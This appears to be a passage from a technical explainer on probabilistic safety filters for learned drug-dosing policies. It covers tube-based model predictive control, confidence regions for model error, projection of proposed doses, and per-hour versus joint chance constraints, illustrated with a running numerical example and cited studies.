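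All these margins assume that the noise is independent from one hour to the next. Fiacchini and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, call this assumption "often unrealistic", and it is doubtful for patients because a fever or a slowly absorbed meal lasts for hours. If the noise in the running example has a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive hours, 0.25 between hours two apart, and so on, the standard deviation of the error rises from 0.83 to 1.27 mg/L and the 95% margin from 1.37 to 2.09 mg/L.

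Fiacchini and Alamo's method needs only upper bounds on the variance and correlations. But it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, so here it would give a margin of at least 5.7 mg/L, more than half the limit. They illustrate it only with numerical examples.

### Bounding the model error

The model-error part of the margin starts from a *confidence region*, a set of parameter values that contains the true ones with probability p_θ. To obtain this region, Wabersich and colleagues use Bayesian regression to update a prior distribution for the parameters with recorded states and inputs, then draw an ellipsoid around the resulting estimate. They enclose the ellipsoid in a polytope. For each corner of the polytope, they calculate how far its predictions can differ from those of the best estimate over all the states and inputs under consideration, and they take the largest difference as the bound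 on the model error. Checking the corners is enough because the predictions are linear in the parameters.

Their calculation assumes normally distributed noise and a normal prior. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos et al., 2026) derives a confidence region from a finite number of measurements for a wide class of nonlinear systems. It requires only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Its tests are also numerical examples.

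For the running example, suppose 95% of patients have a retention factor of 0.88 or less. At 0.88, the model error is 0.08·x, which has no upper bound unless the level x does. Wabersich and colleagues face the same problem with every linear model, and they assume that the error stops growing outside some large region of states. If that region ends at 10 mg/L, the model error is at most 0.8 mg/L per hour.

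Wabersich and colleagues then look for a *robustly invariant set*, which the model part, e_m, can never leave once inside, as long as each hour's model error stays within its bound. With K = −0.3, the set of errors up to 1.6 mg/L qualifies, because if e_m is at most 1.6 now, it is at most 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 1.6 an hour later. Since e_m starts at zero, it never exceeds 1.6. With several states, they fix the shape of an ellipsoid in advance and compute the smallest size that passes this one-step check.

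Feedback matters more for model error than for noise. Without feedback, the bound on e_m is 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 mg/L, because errors of the same sign accumulate for longer before they fade.

### Why the probabilities multiply

The combined tube contains every sum of an error from the invariant set and an error from the reachable set. If the reachable set has probability p_s, the combined tube holds with probability at least p_θ·p_s. The proof has four steps:

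1. With probability at least p_θ, the patient's true parameters lie in the confidence region. If they do, the model error respects its bound whatever the noise does, so e_m stays in the invariant set at every hour.
2. At any given hour, e_s lies in the reachable set with probability at least p_s. This depends only on the noise.
3. The patient's parameters and the noise during treatment are independent, so both events occur together with probability at least p_θ·p_s.
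4. When both occur, the total error e_m + e_s lies in the combined tube.

Wabersich and colleagues give a shorter proof that multiplies the probabilities for e_m and e_s, treating the two as independent. The two are not strictly independent, because the model error is proportional to the drug level, so noise that raises the level also enlarges the error. Starting from the parameters, as in step 1, avoids the problem.

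Assuming independence makes little difference. If the bounds on the parameters and the noise each hold with 95% probability, both hold with probability 90.25% when they are independent. Without independence, the probability is still at least 90%, because each bound fails at most 5% of the time.

Restoring 95% overall requires about 97.5% for each part. In the running example with feedback, this raises the noise margin from 0.95 to 1.13 mg/L. If retention factors are normally distributed around 0.8, it also raises the model margin from 1.6 to 1.9.

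### The tightened limits

The *tightened limit* is the clinical limit minus the width of the tube. If the nominal level is below the tightened limit and the error is inside the tube, the real level is below the clinical limit. The tightened limit therefore replaces the constraint on probabilities with an ordinary constraint on z, which the filter can check when it searches for the nearest safe dose.

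| What the margin covers | Feedback gain | Margin (mg/L) | Tightened limit (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | none | 1.37 | 8.63 |
| Noise | −0.3 | 0.95 | 9.05 |
| Noise and retention factors up to 0.88 | none | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| Noise and retention factors up to 0.88 | −0.3 | 2.55 | 7.45 |

Feedback narrows the tube but uses up some of the dose range. To correct an upward error of 0.95 mg/L, the pump must reduce the dose by 0.3 × 0.95, so the planned dose must stay above about 0.29 mg/L per hour. To leave room for the full margin of 2.55 mg/L, it must stay above about 0.77. A constant dose of 0.77 holds the nominal level at 3.8 mg/L, so the filter's plan could no longer clear the drug from the body completely.

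The margin that protects slow clearers also limits typical patients to a steady planned level of at most 7.45 mg/L instead of 9.05, even though the model is right for them. At 7.45 mg/L, a typical patient's level exceeds 10 mg/L in about one hour in 200,000, while the chance constraint would allow one in 20.

A patient with a retention factor of 0.88 needs nearly all of the margin. When the nominal level is 7.45 mg/L, this patient's real level averages 8.87 mg/L and stays below 9.88 mg/L in 95% of hours. The patient from the first section, who clears the drug half as fast as normal and has a retention factor of 0.9, is outside the confidence region. On the same plan, that patient's level would exceed 10 mg/L in about 14% of hours.

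The car's limits also tightened by very different amounts. Wabersich and colleagues calculated a 98% tube from 30 seconds of driving data. It reduced the maximum distance from the centre of the road from 1 metre to 0.87, but cut the maximum forward acceleration from 2 to 0.44 metres per second squared. More data made the tubes narrower.

The one-sided margins also depend on never resetting the nominal state to the measured one, although resetting would let the plan respond to what has happened. Hewing and Zeilinger reset whenever a feasible plan exists from the measured state. They prove that the tube still holds if it is symmetric and the noise distribution has a single central peak, but their proof doesn't cover one-sided sets, which aren't symmetric.

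They also simulated an older controller that resets and uses one-sided limits. It was supposed to respect one limit with 80% probability, but did so only 76.6% of the time over 500 runs. The running example suggests why. When the level happens to fall below the plan, it leaves room for a later upward error, but after a reset the planner can use up that room by giving more drug.

Not resetting also has a drawback. When Hewing and Zeilinger added large disturbances that the model did not include, their own controller respected the limit immediately afterwards in 72% of cases, compared with 32% for the older controller, which resets less readily. Wabersich and colleagues never reset, and rely on the feedback term to respond to measurements.

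### When the correction would need a negative dose

Because normal noise has no bound, the feedback formula sometimes calls for a dose below zero. Wabersich and colleagues require only that the dose respects its limits with a stated probability. A pump has no such latitude: when the formula gives a negative number, it delivers nothing. Ignoring model error, the error in the running example then follows

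e(k+1) = 0.8·e(k) − min(v(k), 0.3·e(k)) + w(k)

The correction is no longer linear in the error. With a planned dose of 0.29, the pump fully corrects errors up to about 0.95 mg/L but only partly corrects larger ones. After an error of 2 mg/L, for example, full correction would reduce the expected error to 1.0 mg/L an hour later, but the pump can only reduce it to 1.3 mg/L. Because the cut-off sometimes raises the error and never lowers it, the real chance of exceeding the 0.95 mg/L margin is above 5%. The difference is slight because the cut-off affects only about one hour in twenty.

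If the planned dose is zero, the pump can't lower it to correct an upward error, but feedback still adds drug whenever the level is below the plan. With the same noise, the error is therefore never lower than it would be without feedback, and often higher, so the 95% margin must be at least 1.37. A filter whose backup plan is to stop the drug therefore cannot use the margin of 0.95. It can turn off feedback and use 1.37, or keep at least 0.29 mg/L per hour in the backup plan and accept a slightly lower probability. This restriction doesn't matter while the plan holds the level steady at 9.05, because the planned dose is then 1.81 and the pump would cut off a correction only after an error of 6 mg/L.

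*Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints and Joint State* (2015) describes linear feedback as generally impractical when inputs have hard limits and disturbances are unbounded. It caps the disturbance values that enter the feedback so that the correction always stays within the limits. In *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances*, Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2025) instead let the limits cut off the correction and bound the effect. In the running example, a partly cut-off correction lies between full correction and none, so the error shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its size each hour. Karam and colleagues calculate a shrinkage factor that is valid for the whole range and use it to build the reachable set.

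The same three researchers, Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2026), build a controller on this idea in *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints*. They prove that it never breaks the input limits and still satisfies the chance constraints on the state. This is close to what a pump needs, but the proof covers only linear systems without parameter error, and the controller is tested only on a numerical example.

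Many patient models are nonlinear. In the Bergman model, insulin action multiplies glucose, so the nominal dose does not cancel out of the error equation. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) bounds how far a random path can stray from the noise-free one and shrinks the safe set by that distance. The method is designed for safety probabilities as high as 99.99% and was tested in numerical experiments. Propofol is an easier case because its compartment equations are linear and only the Hill curve is not, so a linear tube is enough for a limit on the drug level.

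### Safety between visits

An hourly check can miss a breach between readings. Suppose a nurse in the running example gives each hour's dose as a single injection at the start of the hour. Holding the level at 9.05 mg/L at every reading requires each injection to raise it by 2.26 mg/L. The level then exceeds the limit every hour, jumping to 11.3 mg/L after the injection and falling back within the limit by the next reading.

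Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, study treatments in which a policy chooses both the dose and the time of the next visit. They prove that a sufficiently tightened limit at each visit keeps the patient safe throughout. Let g(x) be a function that is zero or negative in safe states, such as the drug level minus 10. For a visit followed by a gap of length T, the tightened quantity is

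H = g(x) + L·[ b·(exp(|λ|T) − 1)/|λ| + γ·exp(|λ|T)·W ]

L is the fastest rate at which g can change with the state. The first term in the bracket covers predictable drift, where b is the drift at the start of the gap and λ is the rate at which a deviation grows. The second term covers disturbances, where W bounds their total size during the gap, except with probability ε, and γ measures how strongly they affect the patient.

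The theorem assumes that the rate L is finite, that the total disturbance is finite at least on average, and that the patient's state moves no faster than b, λ and γ allow. It also assumes that there are at most K visits and that H is zero or less at each of them with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is no more than α/(2K), the patient stays safe for the whole treatment with probability at least 1 − α. The factor of 2 appears because safety can fail in a gap in two ways, through an unusually large disturbance or a positive H, each with probability at most ε. Over K gaps, the total risk is therefore at most 2Kε, which is at most α.

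This guarantee covers the whole course of treatment at once, so it is stronger than a separate guarantee for each hour, but it can require very large margins. For 95% safety over eight visits, ε is about 0.003. If only the mean square of the total disturbance is known, W has to be 18 times the root mean square. If the total disturbance is sub-Gaussian, W only has to be its mean plus 3.4 times its spread.

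The formula also treats every deviation as if it grew, even in a patient whose body removes the drug. Suppose the level is 6 mg/L and a constant infusion is raising it towards 8. Without noise, the level never gets near 10, however long the gap. But with |λ| set to the running example's removal rate of 0.223 per hour, H becomes positive for gaps longer than 4.9 hours. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using |λ| is conservative when deviations shrink.

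They did not use this margin in their experiments because λ is unknown for real patients. They propose estimating it from recorded changes between consecutive visits, but these changes miss any peak between visits. They used a constant margin because one that depended on the length of the gap between visits made training unstable. The safety limit was a blood lactate of 8.5 mmol/L, but they trained the policies against stricter limits of 2.8 to 3.5 mmol/L, depending on the number of visits. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and Wang and colleagues note that levels above 4 mmol/L are already associated with a significantly higher risk of death.

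The main test used a simulator fitted to the records of one sepsis patient. With eight visits, a policy trained under the constraint and free to choose its visit times kept lactate below 8.5 in all 500 simulated runs. A policy trained the same way but with equally spaced visits did so in 0.6% of runs. Both results cover only hour 20 onwards, so they do not test the theorem's guarantee for the whole treatment. The share of safe runs was also sensitive to the margin, and with ten visits it changed sharply as the training limit moved between 2.8 and 3.3.

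## How the proposed dose is replaced by the nearest safe one

Once the tightened limits are fixed, the filter searches at every step for a sequence of doses that keeps the nominal state within those limits and ends in a state from which the patient can stay safe. If such a sequence can start with the proposed dose, the pump delivers that dose unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks a sequence whose first dose is as close to the proposed one as possible. The rest of the sequence becomes the backup plan.

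### The problem solved at each step

Suppose the learned policy proposes a dose u_L when the measured state is x. The filter of Wabersich and colleagues chooses N planned doses, v₀, v₁ and so on, that minimise

|u_L − v₀ − K·(x − z₀)|

The plan has to meet these conditions, where i runs over the planned steps from 0 to N − 1:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| zᵢ₊₁ = A·zᵢ + B·vᵢ | The nominal state follows the patient model, without noise or model error |
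| zᵢ lies within the tightened limits | Leaves room for the tube |
| vᵢ lies within the tightened dose limits | Leaves room for the feedback correction |
| z_N lies in the terminal set | Keeps the patient safe after the plan ends |
| z₀ = z(k) | Starts the plan from the nominal state carried forward from the previous step |

The pump delivers v₀ + K·(x − z₀), so the minimised quantity is the gap between the proposed dose and the delivered one. It has no term for how well the treatment works, which is left to the learned policy. It also has no term for the later doses, which only have to exist.

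The *horizon* is the number of planned steps, N. The *terminal set* covers the time after the horizon. It is a set of nominal states within the tightened limits, together with a dosing rule that uses only permitted doses and keeps the nominal state in the set. In the running example with noise only and a feedback gain of −0.3, the set can contain every level from 0 to the tightened limit of 9.05 mg/L. The rule can give 0.29 mg/L per hour, the smallest planned dose that leaves room for feedback. Even from 9.05, this dose takes the nominal level down to 7.53. A horizon of one hour is enough because every permitted level is in the terminal set.

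Slower drugs need a longer planning horizon. In a noise-free example with the drug that a nurse injects under the skin, the terminal set contains all states with at most 10 mg/L in the blood and 4 under the skin. A patient in this set never leaves it if injections stop. A patient with 6 in the blood and 9 under the skin starts outside the set. After one hour without injections, 4.5 is still under the skin, which is above the limit of 4, so a one-hour plan fails. After two hours, the patient has 9.7 in the blood and 2.3 under the skin, so a two-hour plan succeeds. With a one-hour horizon, the filter would have no plan for this patient, even though the patient is safe.

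Wabersich and colleagues start with the smallest possible terminal set, which contains only the state zero. That set would not work here, because the body removes a fraction of the drug each hour and the level never quite reaches zero. But their method of enlarging the set would still work. It adds the nominal states from earlier successful plans and every mixture of those states. A mixture is safe because the model is linear, so if two plans keep two patients within limits, the average of the plans does the same for a patient whose state is halfway between theirs.

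Yousefi and colleagues computed the safe states for propofol in advance, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. The method here instead solves an optimisation problem at every step and counts a state as safe if that problem has a solution. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write the noise-free version as a quadratic program, which here minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. A six-hour insulin plan in five-minute steps would have 72 unknown doses, and the solver would have five minutes to find them. Since many backup plans can share the same first dose, Yin and colleagues add a tiny penalty on the later doses to make the solution unique.

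They also propose learning the inequalities by reinforcement learning, without a model of the system, and then checking the finished filter mathematically. But the check uses the true A and B, so using it for a patient would require the model that the learning was meant to avoid.

### Why one plan guarantees the next

A filter that sometimes found no plan would be of little use at the moments that matter most. Wabersich and colleagues prove that this cannot happen once the filter has found its first plan, a property that control engineers call *recursive feasibility*:

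1. At hour k, the filter has a plan that meets every condition and takes the nominal state through z₁, z₂ and so on to z_N.
2. An hour later, the nominal state is exactly z₁, because it follows the model alone. Noise has moved the real state but not the nominal one.
3. The remaining planned doses still lead from z₁ to z_N, and the filter has already checked them.
4. The terminal rule supplies one more dose. It is a permitted dose, and it keeps the nominal state in the terminal set.
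5. The filter therefore has at least one valid plan at hour k + 1. The same argument applies at every later hour.

The nominal state therefore stays within the tightened limits throughout treatment. At each hour, the real state lies in the tube around the nominal state with the stated probability, so the chance constraint holds whatever dose the learned policy proposes.

The proof assumes a valid first plan. In the running example, a patient who arrives with a level of 9.5 mg/L is above the tightened limit and has no valid plan, although stopping the pump would bring the level down to about 7.6 mg/L within an hour. A hospital would need a separate rule for getting such patients started.

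### One hour of the running example

Suppose the nominal level is 6 mg/L, the measured level is 7, and the learned policy proposes a dose of 5. The feedback gain is −0.3, and the margin covers only noise.

1. The next nominal level is 0.8 × 6 + v₀, and it must not exceed 9.05. So v₀ can be at most 4.25.
2. The real level is 1 mg/L above the nominal one, so feedback subtracts 0.3 from whatever the filter plans.
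3. To deliver the proposed 5, the filter would have to plan 5.3. The closest it can get is 4.25, so the pump delivers 4.25 − 0.3 = 3.95.

The nominal level moves to 9.05 and the real level to about 9.55. If the real level is exactly 9.55 at the next reading and the policy proposes 5 again, the planned dose can be at most 1.81. Feedback then subtracts 0.15, so the pump delivers 1.66.

When the expected level is 9.55, the chance of exceeding 10 in the next hour is about 18%. It can be this high because the stated 95% applies to each hour as predicted at the start of treatment, before the high reading is known.

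Without feedback, K is zero and the filter minimises |u_L − v₀|. The measured level can then affect the result only through the learned policy's proposed dose, u_L. The tightened limit is 8.63, so the filter caps the dose at 8.63 − 4.8 = 3.83 whether the sensor reads 5 or 12.

Feedback can also raise a dose. If the measured level is 5 and the policy proposes no drug, the filter still delivers 0.59, which is the minimum planned dose of 0.29 plus a correction of 0.3. This increase serves no purpose when the level has only an upper limit. Giving less than the filter's dose can only lower later levels, even after feedback makes up part of the difference, so engineers could allow every smaller dose without weakening the protection against an overdose. They could not do this if the level also had a lower limit.

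### Why the nominal state is not reset

The table compares the doses delivered when the nominal level is 6 but the sensor reads 7. The filter either carries the nominal level forward or resets it to the measured level. The tightened limit is 9.05 in both cases, and the proposed dose is 5 throughout.

| Measured level (mg/L) | Carried forward, gain −0.3 | Carried forward, no feedback | Reset to the measurement |
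|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.55 | 3.83 | 5.00 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.83 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 3.35 | 3.83 | 1.85 |
| 12 | 2.45 | 3.83 | no solution |

Wabersich and colleagues let measurements affect only the objective and do not use them to reset the plan's starting point, even though resetting looks more sensible after a high reading. Resetting would break step 2 of the proof, because noise could then move the starting point, and a large enough disturbance can leave the filter without a solution. It would also undermine the one-sided margins. Other stochastic controllers reset anyway and add a recovery procedure for when no solution exists.

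An earlier filter by the same group, described in Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), has more freedom because it can choose any nominal starting state whose tube contains the measured one. It assumes that disturbances have a known maximum. If the noise in the running example never exceeded 1 mg/L, the error under feedback would never exceed 2, and the tightened limit would be 8. With a measured level of 7, the filter would choose a nominal level of 5 and deliver up to 3.4. In the worst case, that dose would take the real level to exactly 10, so the filter is no more cautious than it needs to be given the reading. One version does not require the terminal set to be invariant under the model, so the problem can become unsolvable. When it does, the filter follows the last valid plan to its end and then switches to the terminal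 rule. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated mass on a spring, with model parameters that were off by 20%.

The last row of the table shows the danger of carrying the nominal state forward. A level of 12 when the planned level is 6 is ten standard deviations off, which noise would not explain but an extra dose that a nurse forgot to record easily could. The filter still has a solution, as the proof guarantees, and would allow the policy to give 2.45 mg/L more to a patient who is already over the limit. A real dosing system would need to stop the pump when the reading is this far from the plan.

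### The test on a simulated car

Wabersich and colleagues applied their filter to a simulated car learning to follow a winding path. Between six-second drives, a search algorithm adjusted a simple linear rule for steering and acceleration. During the drives, the filter planned 30 steps of a tenth of a second each, using its 98% tubes. Its terminal set contained states in which the car was in the middle of the road, heading straight and not accelerating.

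The car left the road in many of the first 30 drives without the filter, but in none with it. A 98% chance constraint would have allowed breaches in up to 36 of the 1,800 steps in those drives, so either the tube was wider than necessary or the car was seldom near the edge. By the end, the filter was changing far fewer actions. Over 100 repeated experiments, the car with the filter learned slightly more slowly on average and in the end followed the path slightly less well.

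This test used a car rather than a patient, and a car is in some ways easier to control. Its steering responds in about a tenth of a second and it can brake, whereas insulin acts slowly and cannot be withdrawn once given.

### The nearest safe dose may not be the best one

Projection can interfere with learning, as Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. Their basic point is that the safe dose nearest the proposed one may not be the best safe dose. Suppose the best doses of two drugs are 4 units each, but the filter limits the total to 6. The nearest permitted combination is 3 and 3. If doses of a and b reduce the benefit by (a − 4)² + 9·(b − 4)² from its maximum, this combination reduces it by 10 points. Giving 2.2 units of the first drug and 3.8 of the second is equally safe by the filter's standard and reduces the benefit by only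 3.6.

With a single drug, the nearest safe dose is also the best safe dose as long as the estimated benefit falls steadily on both sides of its peak. But the estimate may be wrong if the policy learned without the filter. For example, the policy may hold back insulin now because its estimate assumes a large later dose that the filter will block.

For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe dose with the highest Q value instead of using projection. The maximum over next actions in the update rule should also include only safe ones. This gives the best safe policy if the Q estimates are accurate.

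Many newer algorithms adjust the policy's parameters directly, following the *policy gradient*, the direction that increases the expected reward. A second learned function, the *critic*, supplies the reward estimates. If the algorithm computes the gradient as though the pump had delivered the proposed dose, the gradient is generally biased. For a policy that always proposes the same dose in the same state, Gros and colleagues correct the gradient with a matrix that removes any change the limit would block. In the two-drug example, raising both proposals equally does not change the delivered doses, because the projection cancels the increase. Raising only the first proposal by a small amount raises the first delivered dose by half that amount and lowers the second equally. If there is only one drug and its dose is at the limit, the matrix is zero, and the algorithm cannot use that state to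 improve the dose.

If the policy instead draws its doses at random, the correction is simpler. The algorithm uses the probability of the dose the policy proposed and the estimated value of the dose the pump delivered. Gros and colleagues extend both results to filters that plan ahead, but they tested only the random version, on a small simulated system with two states and bounded noise.

### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

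*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a policy with a safety filter in place. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic learns what happens after each proposed dose, including the effect of the projection. The second treats the filter as part of the policy, so the critic learns what happens after each delivered dose, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to find how a change in the proposed dose would change the delivered one.

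In theory, the best achievable reward is the same either way. Even the training updates are identical for algorithms that draw doses at random and whose critic only estimates how good each state is. The choice matters for policies without randomness, because of a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*.

In the example hour above, proposals of 4, 5 and 50 mg/L all become 3.95 mg/L, so the patient's response and the reward are the same for each. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives every proposal above 3.95 the same value, so its gradient there is zero and the policy can't learn from it to lower its proposals. Real critics are imperfect, and their errors often leave enough gradient for learning to continue. If the filter is part of the policy, the projection itself has zero gradient above 3.95, so the policy gets no gradient there from any critic.

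The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared gap between the proposed and delivered doses. With a weight of 1 and a delivered dose of 3.95, the penalty is 0.0025 for a proposal of 4, 1.1 for a proposal of 5 and about 2,100 for a proposal of 50. The penalty restores the reward's slope above the limit, but it also changes the goal by rewarding the policy for avoiding states in which the filter intervenes, even if the best treatment is at the limit.

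Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated, non-medical tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. When the policy was deterministic and training included no penalties or similar terms, placing the filter in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the two designs were close. Several training runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With such terms added, the best version with the filter in the policy did at least as well on every task but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. However, large penalties made the environment version much worse on the pendulum and slightly hurt a stochastic policy on the obstacle task.

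The environment version is the natural first choice for a dosing policy because it works with any learning algorithm and needs no derivatives of the filter. Those derivatives are also least informative for a single drug, because they are zero whenever the filter holds the dose at its limit.

### When filtering costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the performance a policy eventually reaches. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone, so any safe policy behaves the same with or without it. The filter also turns whatever an unsafe policy proposes into safe behaviour. Training with the filter therefore searches exactly the set of safe behaviours, and the best policy it can find is the best safe policy. This holds for any safe replacement, even if it is not the nearest safe action.

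This is compatible with the loss that Gros and colleagues describe, which arises when the algorithm ignores the filter during training. In Oh's theorem, the same filter is present during training and use. The theorem also assumes that

- the filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set;
- every training run starts inside that set;
- the system and the filter do not change over time, and rewards are bounded;
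- safety means a failure probability of exactly zero.

A probabilistic dosing filter does not meet these conditions. With normal noise, no drug level in the running example is safe with probability one, so the largest safe set is empty and the theorem guarantees nothing. The filter is also not minimally restrictive. Even if a typical patient would do best at 8.5 mg/L, the margin for patients who clear the drug slowly limits the plan to 7.45 mg/L, however much the policy is trained.

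Carrying the nominal state forward causes another difficulty, because the delivered dose then depends on the nominal level. With a measured level of 7 and a proposed dose of 5, the pump delivers 3.95 if the nominal level is 6, but only 2.95 if it is 8. If the policy receives only the measured level, the same proposed dose in what appears to be the same state can have different effects. Engineers can fix this by adding the nominal level to the policy's input. If the patient's parameters also stay constant, training can then find the best policy that the filter permits, though this may not be the best safe policy.

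Oh and colleagues tested their theory on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs each. One filter simulated the consequences of each action to check that the car could still stop, and it had no safety violations. Another relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, and it had some violations but fewer than the unfiltered algorithms. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered algorithms. On one task the first filter also made learning much faster, probably because the car spent less time on actions that led to crashes. Wabersich's car, by contrast, did slightly worse with a filter. One likely reason is that Oh's first filter tested actions in the simulator itself, while Wabersich's had to allow for errors in a model estimated from 30 seconds of driving.

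### Constraints imposed during training

Hospital records contain doses that clinicians gave with no filter running. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) accept this and build the safety constraints into training instead of filtering doses afterwards. Nothing checks the doses that the trained policy chooses.

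They used records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database. The records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, and the policy chooses a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose at each step from 13 patient features. The reward rises as a standard score of organ failure falls. Training takes place in a patient model learned from the records, under two kinds of constraint:

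- Physiological constraints limit how often blood oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output below 0.5 mL/kg per hour.
- A *guardian* flags combinations of patient state and dose that are rare in the records, and training limits how often the policy leads to them. In such places the learned model has little data behind it, so its predictions are unreliable.

| Treatment | Estimated mortality | Agreement with clinicians |
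|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own | 6.32% | |
| Policy with both kinds of constraint | 1.38% | 54.9% |
| Policy with the guardian only | 2.32% | 57.1% |
| Policy with physiological constraints only | not available | 0.004% |

The guardian seems to matter most. Without it, the policy's doses almost never matched the clinicians', and its fluid doses changed about 76 times as much between steps as theirs did. The physiological constraints alone did not prevent this because they are checked using the same patient model that fails on unusual doses. The comparison is imperfect because the policy with only the guardian used a related but different training algorithm.

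The mortality figures are estimates from past records, and the study treated no patients. The best policy's choices differed from the clinicians' in nearly half of its decisions, and the records don't contain the outcomes those choices would have had. The estimated fall in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38% is a reason to investigate further, but it would be rash to expect a similar fall in practice.

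The constraints also differ from a filter because they limit the expected total of unsafe steps, averaged over patients, while a filter checks each dose for the patient being treated. For the guardian, Yan and colleagues turn this limit on the average into a limit on probability by choosing a discount factor close to 1. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the chance of ever leaving the familiar region over 18 steps is at most the expected discounted count divided by 0.99¹⁸ (about 0.83). An expected count of about 0.04 or less therefore keeps that chance below 5%, as long as the learned patient model is right.

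The theorem on how much data the guardian needs probably contains a misprint. As printed, it squares the number of samples, so 16 would be enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference in the share of outliers with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for such bounds, squares the difference instead and would require about 23,000. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues replaced the theorem's guardian with a simpler, faster approximation.

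The stated reason for constraining the policy in advance is that real-time corrections are infeasible in medical treatment. This is reasonable for sepsis, where a clinician reviews doses every few hours and no accurate patient model exists. It is less convincing for insulin, because commercial pumps already suspend or reduce delivery automatically when a model predicts low glucose.

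## What the stated probability covers

Patients who hear that a safety filter keeps their drug level within the limit "with 95% probability" might conclude that they have a 5% chance of ever exceeding it, or that they will exceed it about 5% of the time. Neither follows. The chance constraint that Wabersich and colleagues prove is, for the running example,

P(x(k) ≤ 10) ≥ 95% at each hour k

The stated probability applies to one hour at a time. It averages over patients as well as noise, and it describes what to expect from a treatment that has not yet begun. It also depends on a distribution of patients that the designer has to assume.

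### One reading or a whole day

A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. If each has a 5% chance of being below 70 mg/dL, the patient can expect 14.4 low readings a day, or 72 minutes. The consensus target is lower, at 4%, or about 58 minutes. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association, 2024) advises clinicians to reduce or change the treatment of a patient who misses the target. A filter could therefore meet its 95% constraint and still leave the patient with enough time below 70 mg/dL to call for a change of treatment. To match the target, the constraint would have to be 96%, or 99% for older adults, whose target is stricter.

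The constraint also does not account for how low readings cluster. An average of 72 minutes a day could come from a short dip every night or from one weekly episode of more than eight hours, which is far more dangerous. For the same reason, the constraint gives little information about the chance of a violation at some point in a day. In the running example with feedback, a patient whose plan stays at the tightened limit of 9.05 mg/L has about a 60% chance of exceeding 10 mg/L at least once in 24 hourly readings.

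A *joint* chance constraint covers the whole period:

P(x(k) ≤ 10 at every hour from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − α

Designers usually enforce it through the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If hour k has a risk of at most ε_k, it is therefore enough that

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ α

A 95% probability of having no low glucose readings over a day leaves a 5% risk. Dividing that risk equally among the day's 288 readings allows each a risk of 0.05/288, or about 0.017%, which amounts to one low reading every 20 days on average.

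The extra margin needed to cover the whole day depends on what the designer knows about the noise. If the errors are normal, the margin grows from 1.64 standard deviations for a single reading to 3.58 for the whole day. If only their variance is known, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality requires 4.4 standard deviations for a single reading and 76 for the whole day, which is too large for any drug limit. The running example has normal noise and only 24 readings a day, so its margin rises from 0.95 to 1.65 mg/L and the tightened limit falls to 8.35 mg/L.

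The union bound overstates the risk when breaches tend to occur together, because it counts each one separately. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes it as quite conservative in practice, even when the risk is divided in the best possible way. The overstatement is small in the running example, where the real risk over 24 hourly readings is about 4.6% and the bound gives 5%. If the same patient had a reading every five minutes, successive errors would be almost identical and the real risk would be about 2%. Even then, the margin would be only 8% wider than necessary, because the tails of a normal distribution fall steeply.

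Dividing the risk unequally can recover some of the lost dose. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares during operation. Suppose the plan comes close to the limit in only four hours of the day. The designer can give each of those hours a risk of 1.2% and each of the other twenty 0.01%, which still adds up to 5%. The margin then falls from 1.65 to 1.30 mg/L in those four hours and rises to 2.15 mg/L in the others, when the plan has room to spare.

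Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, avoids dividing the risk at all. He collects complete error trajectories, each covering the whole planning horizon, and fits one tube around them. In the simplest version, the designer fixes the tube's shape in advance and makes it just large enough to enclose all N recorded trajectories. Then, with confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory leaves the tube with probability at most ε, where

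(1 − ε)^N = β

For a risk of 5% and a confidence of 99%, N is 90 trajectories. The errors within a trajectory can have any distribution and any correlation, but the trajectories must be independent. One day from each of 90 patients would qualify, but 90 days from a single patient would not support a claim about other patients. In Calafiore's numerical experiments, the single tube needed smaller margins than the union bound and still kept the simulated system safe.

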